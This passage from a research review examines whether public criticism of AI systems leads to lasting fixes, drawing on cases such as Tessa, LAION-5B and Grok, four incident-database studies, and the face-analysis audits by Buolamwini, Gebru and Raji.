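The association had offered Tessa since February 2022. In May 2023, the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it would direct people to the chatbot. The report made many more people aware of Tessa. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots of the harmful advice, and they spread quickly. This was the first complaint about Tessa to become widely known, after 15 months of use. One of the association's vice-presidents accused the activist of lying,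 then retracted the comment. Two days after the activist's post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

Consumer products were taken down faster than government systems used on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also much easier to abandon than software that other processes depended on. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts could force the others to, but litigation was slow and very expensive. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

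Publicity seemed to matter a great deal. Owners responded sooner to posts that went viral, and they were less likely to fix or abandon a system when they settled complaints privately. The researchers also found that an abandoned system often continues to have effects. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and it still had contracts with other cities. Most owners never reviewed the decisions their algorithms had already made. Employers, for example, did not reread rejected applications.

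These findings fit the recent cases fairly well, but they can't show how likely a campaign is to succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, which favours famous ones. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined a much broader collection of 1,060 incidents and found that only 4% ended with a product or feature being discontinued. Johnson and colleagues also suspected that shareholders or financial forecasts had influenced some decisions without appearing in public sources, and few owners gave any explanation. Johnson and colleagues' list of causes may therefore overstate the role of publicity.

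LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset within a day, even though many developers relied on it. It could do so because those developers already had copies and did not need LAION to keep running anything. An owner can therefore withdraw something downloadable quite easily, but doing so achieves much less than shutting down a hosted system, because existing copies remain usable.

### When a quick withdrawal is worth it

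Speed matters most when a system is producing harm in bulk. At the rate the New York Times measured, Grok produced about 200,000 more sexualised images of women each day that xAI left its editing tools open to everyone. A developer can also switch a feature off before it understands the fault, as Google did with Gemini's images, and switch it back on if the critics turn out to be wrong.

Research suffered when LAION took its dataset down. For eight months, researchers had no proper way to obtain a dataset that much of their field had used as a reference. LAION argues that scientists need open datasets because they can repeat an experiment only if they know what a model learned from, and many developers keep that secret. Still, it is hard to see what else LAION could have done, because anyone who downloaded the linked images risked possessing child abuse material.

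Taking a system down also reduces outside scrutiny. LAION points out that anyone can inspect an open dataset, and Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public. Google had trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, and an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. Google's 2022 decision not to release Imagen was responsible, but it also meant that Google avoided the kind of public examination LAION went through. OpenAI told O'Brien and Hadero that it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders couldn't run Thiel's test on the data it did use.

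If the most open organisations suffer the most embarrassment, others will learn to publish less. There is some evidence of this. After the outcry over Galactica, Meta made researchers apply for its next model, and LeCun blamed the critics' tone. But after Blackburn's complaint, Google released Gemma 4 with downloadable weights and a licence that Schmid describes as allowing full commercial use without restrictions, so one scandal evidently did not outweigh whatever Google gains from giving its models away.

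Developers can reduce these drawbacks by keeping a system open to vetted researchers after closing it to the public, and by announcing what must change before it returns. LAION did something similar when it reissued its dataset, requiring people to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it. Critics can help by privately notifying the developer a few days before they publish. Short notice would have been enough for LAION, which acted on the day it heard of the problem.

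None of this recalls a model that people have already downloaded. Thiel asked legitimate platforms to stop hosting the old Stable Diffusion, which would at least make it harder to find. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child safety organisation, suggested that companies fingerprint misused models the way they already fingerprint abuse images, so that platforms could recognise them. A simple fingerprint would catch exact copies, but training the model even a little further would change the file, and the altered version would need a new fingerprint.

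## How often criticism leads to a lasting fix

Famous cases such as Galactica, Tay and Grok can't show how often criticism works, because the press usually stops covering a complaint that the company ignores. Four groups of researchers have instead studied hundreds or thousands of recorded incidents. Their figures suggest that companies often comment after an incident, but reports of a repair are much rarer. None of the four checked whether the repairs lasted.

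### How the researchers counted

All four relied on public databases that consist mostly of news stories. These databases are the AI Incident Database, the volunteer-maintained AIAAIC Repository, and the AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news reports from around the world. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the monitor.

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. Two of the researchers sorted the incidents by kind of victim. The team also read all the reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response. They checked each other's labels but gave no error rate.

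Xiao and colleagues took 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They identified ten kinds of response by reading 200 of the incidents, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to search for the same ten in all 1,060. To check the model, three people coded 20 incidents for each kind of response. The model's labels matched theirs 87% of the time for what had happened and 79% for who had done it.

Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries from all three databases, with one news article for each. A smaller OpenAI model listed the responses reported in each article, then gave the entry up to five labels from a list of 32. A second AI model compared 375 of the listed responses with the original articles and judged 87% of them faithful. Two people also labelled 300 entries. They agreed on 66% of all the labels that either of them used, while the model's agreement with each of them was 76% and 81%.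 The model's labelling therefore seems reasonable, but the categories are less reliable because the two people often interpreted them differently.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicate entries from the same databases into 9,001 incidents. They kept the 1,901 that involved a company with reports to American investors from before and after the incident. An AI model sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. Its agreement with a person was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from the reports, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

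### What companies say

The editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses in 2023. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, so that others could avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 5% of the incidents. Most recorded the reaction of someone outside the responsible company, such as a victim or a lawmaker, or quoted a statement that a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that the company had volunteered.

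(The paper gives the five as a share of 64 reports in one place and of 163 in another. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the researchers also report that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition, and 158 out of 163 is 97%.)

The five responses included Microsoft's apology for Tay, Google's statement about Gemini's pictures, and a report from the maker of a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. None contained enough technical detail for another developer to learn much.

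Knowing whom to blame did not make a response more likely. One company had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system, mostly deepfakes, were 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. In one of them, fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and the state promised new laws. The strong public reaction was aimed at whoever had made the pictures, not at the developer of the software.

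Xiao and colleagues used a much looser definition and found that those responsible made a statement in 51% of incidents. Their category includes denials, excuses and apologies, which span all three of Coombs's classes of reply, and they did not count the classes separately.

In Popchanovska and colleagues' data, explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of entries with a classified response, depending on the database. Its share of all labels was lower, at 1.2% (288 of 23,994), because most entries had several labels.

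The researchers acknowledge that even this is probably an underestimate, because a company's silence rarely leads to an article. The model found no response in 2,803 entries (29%). Some of those articles did not describe an AI incident, but others may concern companies that stayed silent. The figures therefore don't show that companies rarely avoid blame.

### What companies change

Xiao and colleagues give the fullest breakdown of what happened after the incidents. One incident can appear in several rows.

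| Reported response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
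| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Of the responses in the table, a design change comes closest to a lasting fix, and it occurred in about one incident in nine. AI companies made nearly all of these changes themselves, typically without outside supervision. Removing harmful content can also help, but the system that produced it may produce more.

The researchers found some form of "remedy" in 15% of incidents. The word suggests help for victims, but here it covers penalties as well as compensation, and regulators or other public bodies were behind 101 of the 114 penalties. A fine may deter a company without giving the victims anything. (In their discussion, the researchers put compensation at 7%, but 65 incidents out of 1,060 is 6%.)

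The rarest responses are the hardest to count accurately. In the check on discontinued products, the model misclassified three of 20 incidents. The true share might be nearer 3% than 4% if all three were false alarms, or nearer 6% if all three were missed cases. Either way, permanent withdrawals like Galactica's are uncommon.

A broader definition gives a higher figure. When the researchers first read through the incidents, they identified 671, or 63%, that were followed by something tangible. They counted investigations with consequences, staff changes and new policies as well as repairs, so the figure does not measure how often the system got better.

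Popchanovska and colleagues found that between 20% and 25% of classified entries mentioned a restriction on a system or its use. This share is far more than 4%, but it includes temporary and partial restrictions, and the total leaves out entries with no reported response.

Whether criticism appears to have led to a lasting fix can depend heavily on when someone checks. The news site CNET published AI-written articles that contained errors and copied phrases from other publishers. Its owner paused them, and in January 2023 CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles. By February, it was reportedly preparing to start again.

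The model did not give a restrictions label to either of the two CNET entries. It did give one to an entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer, apparently because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated tool for summarising news. Such mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of entries, but they make any single entry a poor guide to what a company did.

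### What companies tell investors

Companies' reports to investors are another source of evidence besides news stories. Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each company had warned of the relevant type of risk before an incident, and whether it did so in its next report.

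For half of the incidents (950 of 1,901), the company did not include the relevant warning before or after the incident. In 845 cases, it had included the warning beforehand and kept it afterwards. Companies added a new warning after only 99 incidents, 9% of those where there had been none. Companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

For 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, companies warned investors about the type of risk, but they did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about this type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's reports did not warn of this type of risk before or after.

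The researchers think companies disclose a harm mainly when it could cost them money. SpaceX's warning to investors about Grok's images fits this explanation, since by then the company was setting aside money for legal claims. The researchers can't prove it, because they could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them. Their matching by type of risk is also only approximate. But even under a much looser test that counted a warning about any kind of AI harm, 26% of the incidents had no warning.

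Warnings to investors don't show whether a company has fixed a system, since it can issue a warning without making repairs and may not mention the repairs it does make. The study is more useful as a check on whether public incidents change what companies will admit in a document with legal consequences. Incidents usually don't change these disclosures, at least not by the next report. The researchers mention some real changes, such as Meta's decision to shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, but attribute them to pressure from courts, regulators or the press. Meta's shutdown came eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

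### Why the figures differ

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot that gives painkiller doses confuses pounds with kilograms. A spokesperson tells the reporter, "We're looking into it," and an engineer quietly fixes the fault a week later. Richards and colleagues would not count the quote as an official response, because the company gave it only when asked. Xiao and colleagues would count it as a statement, and Popchanovska and colleagues would probably record an investigation. Allmendinger and colleagues would find nothing unless the company also warned its investors, and none of the four groups would record the repair.

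Developers often retrain models and adjust filters but seldom announce which complaint prompted a change, so nobody knows how many fixes go unrecorded. These omissions make the recorded share of criticism that leads to a fix too low. The databases also count an announced fix as a response even if it never happens or doesn't work, which makes the share too high. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

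The databases also miss fixes that come late. For each entry, Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first linked article, which would often have appeared before the company had time to do much. The other databases depend on people continuing to look for new articles. Richards and colleagues heard from one frequent contributor to the AI Incident Database who stopped searching for articles about an incident when the new ones were no longer interesting, or when time ran out. Few people are likely to be interested in a report that a chatbot still works properly a year later.

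Reporters choose incidents that are surprising or controversial, and the AI Incident Database takes almost all its reports from the English-language press. Companies are probably more likely to respond to incidents that get press coverage, so the typical harm may get even less of a response than these studies suggest. The same event can also appear in more than one database. Allmendinger and colleagues removed these duplicates, but Popchanovska and colleagues kept them, which gives widely reported incidents extra weight.

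Many of the incidents have nothing to do with generative models, and none of the main percentages in the four studies is for generative models alone. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes, and the compensation that Xiao and colleagues recorded includes $2.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash in a dispute over tips. Car makers work under safety laws that allow for recalls, and privacy regulators have years of experience with facial recognition. Chatbots have a shorter legal history, so the share of chatbot incidents that end in a recall or a fine could be quite different.

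### What the figures show about experts

These studies can't show how often experts succeed, because the databases list incidents, not criticisms. Calculating a success rate would require a record of every warning experts gave, including private ones, and of what each company did next. If a pharmacist emails the developer about the wrong doses, there may be no record of it, whether the developer fixes them the next day or she hears nothing and gives up. The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues want could provide this record if companies also published what they did with each report.

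Experts seem to have investigated very few of the incidents counted by Xiao and colleagues. Academics investigated 0.6% and auditors and oversight boards 0.8%, compared with 7% for journalists and 21% for regulators and other public bodies. The figures may undercount academics, because a journalist who writes about an academic's discovery may get the credit. The model was also especially unreliable at identifying who had carried out an investigation, agreeing with people only 65% of the time.

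Experts probably pay more attention to popular products and serious harms, which companies have other reasons to address. Comparing incidents that experts criticised with those they didn't is therefore likely to overstate the effect of criticism. For example, if companies fixed 30% of the systems that experts criticised and 10% of the rest, some of the difference would come from which systems experts chose to criticise.

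Some evidence supports taking complaints to someone with legal power. Xiao and colleagues judged that legal cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties. Among incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found only seven in which a company that both built and ran the system had harmed users. In three, authorities held the company to account, sometimes under existing trade or data laws. In the other four, the company mostly issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. Seven incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and regulators may pick cases they expect to win.

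### A face-analysis audit and its sequel

The best before-and-after evidence in this field comes from a technology that predates generative models. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. The photographs were of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women.

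The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017, without naming the companies in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

The table shows how much higher each product's error rate was for darker-skinned women than for the group on which it did best. Since the best group's error rate was below 1%, the gap nearly equals the error rate for darker-skinned women.

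| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions. IBM took 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about half a year. Overall error rates fell too, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not come at the expense of anyone else. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

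IBM's result also shows why outsiders should do the second test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. That may be reasonable for a customer who discards the doubtful answers, but it leaves out most of the errors that everyone else would see.

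IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it had some influence on the repairs. Being named may not have been the only cause, because the companies were also competitors and each had a reason not to be the only one left with a bad score.

But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products might have improved just as much from an even worse start. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name, and there were only five companies. The named ones may already have been working on the problem, or may have been quicker to update their products. Kairos had publicly taken the first audit seriously, so a lack of concern doesn't easily explain its poor result. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start and randomly chosen which to name.

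The repairs may also have been narrow. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the first paper explained how to build a similar set, and they could have tuned their products to one. *Saving Face* (2020) found in a later test that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which critics had publicly tested both companies before they released updates. The researchers suggested that audits may encourage companies to fix only the task that the public has seen them fail.

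Amazon's improvement is some further evidence that being named matters. A 2019 study showed the limits of these repairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly on checking whether two photographs show the same person rather than on guessing gender. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. These errors matter much more than gender misclassification to someone the police wrongly identify.

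In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. The audit had helped campaigners make their case, but the protests make it impossible to say how much it contributed to these decisions.

### Repeating the test on generative models

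A good test of whether criticism leads to a lasting fix would use the same prompts before and after the criticism and include companies that had not been criticized. Some tests of generative models do part of this. Reuters reporters tested Grok twice, but both times after X had announced its restrictions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT twice, but changed its prompts between the tests. OpenAI came closer when it had clinicians compare an older model with a newer one, but it did not include companies that had not been criticized.

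An outside team could measure how often criticism leads to a lasting fix by putting a secret set of questions to models from several developers. It would publish results that name only some of the developers, then repeat the test on all of them a few months later. To find out whether a fix was narrow, it could add unpublished questions about related harms.

Testing a chatbot this way would be harder than testing face analysis. The face analysis researchers treated one answer as correct for each photograph, but the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies often disagreed with each other. A chatbot's answers also vary, so the team would need many of them. A drop from ten bad answers in 100 before the criticism to five in 100 afterwards could easily be luck, while a drop from 100 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000 would be convincing.

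The team would also need to record the exact version it tested, because developers often replace a model within months. A fix to one version may not carry over to the next, so the team would have to ask each new model the same questions for as long as people use the product.
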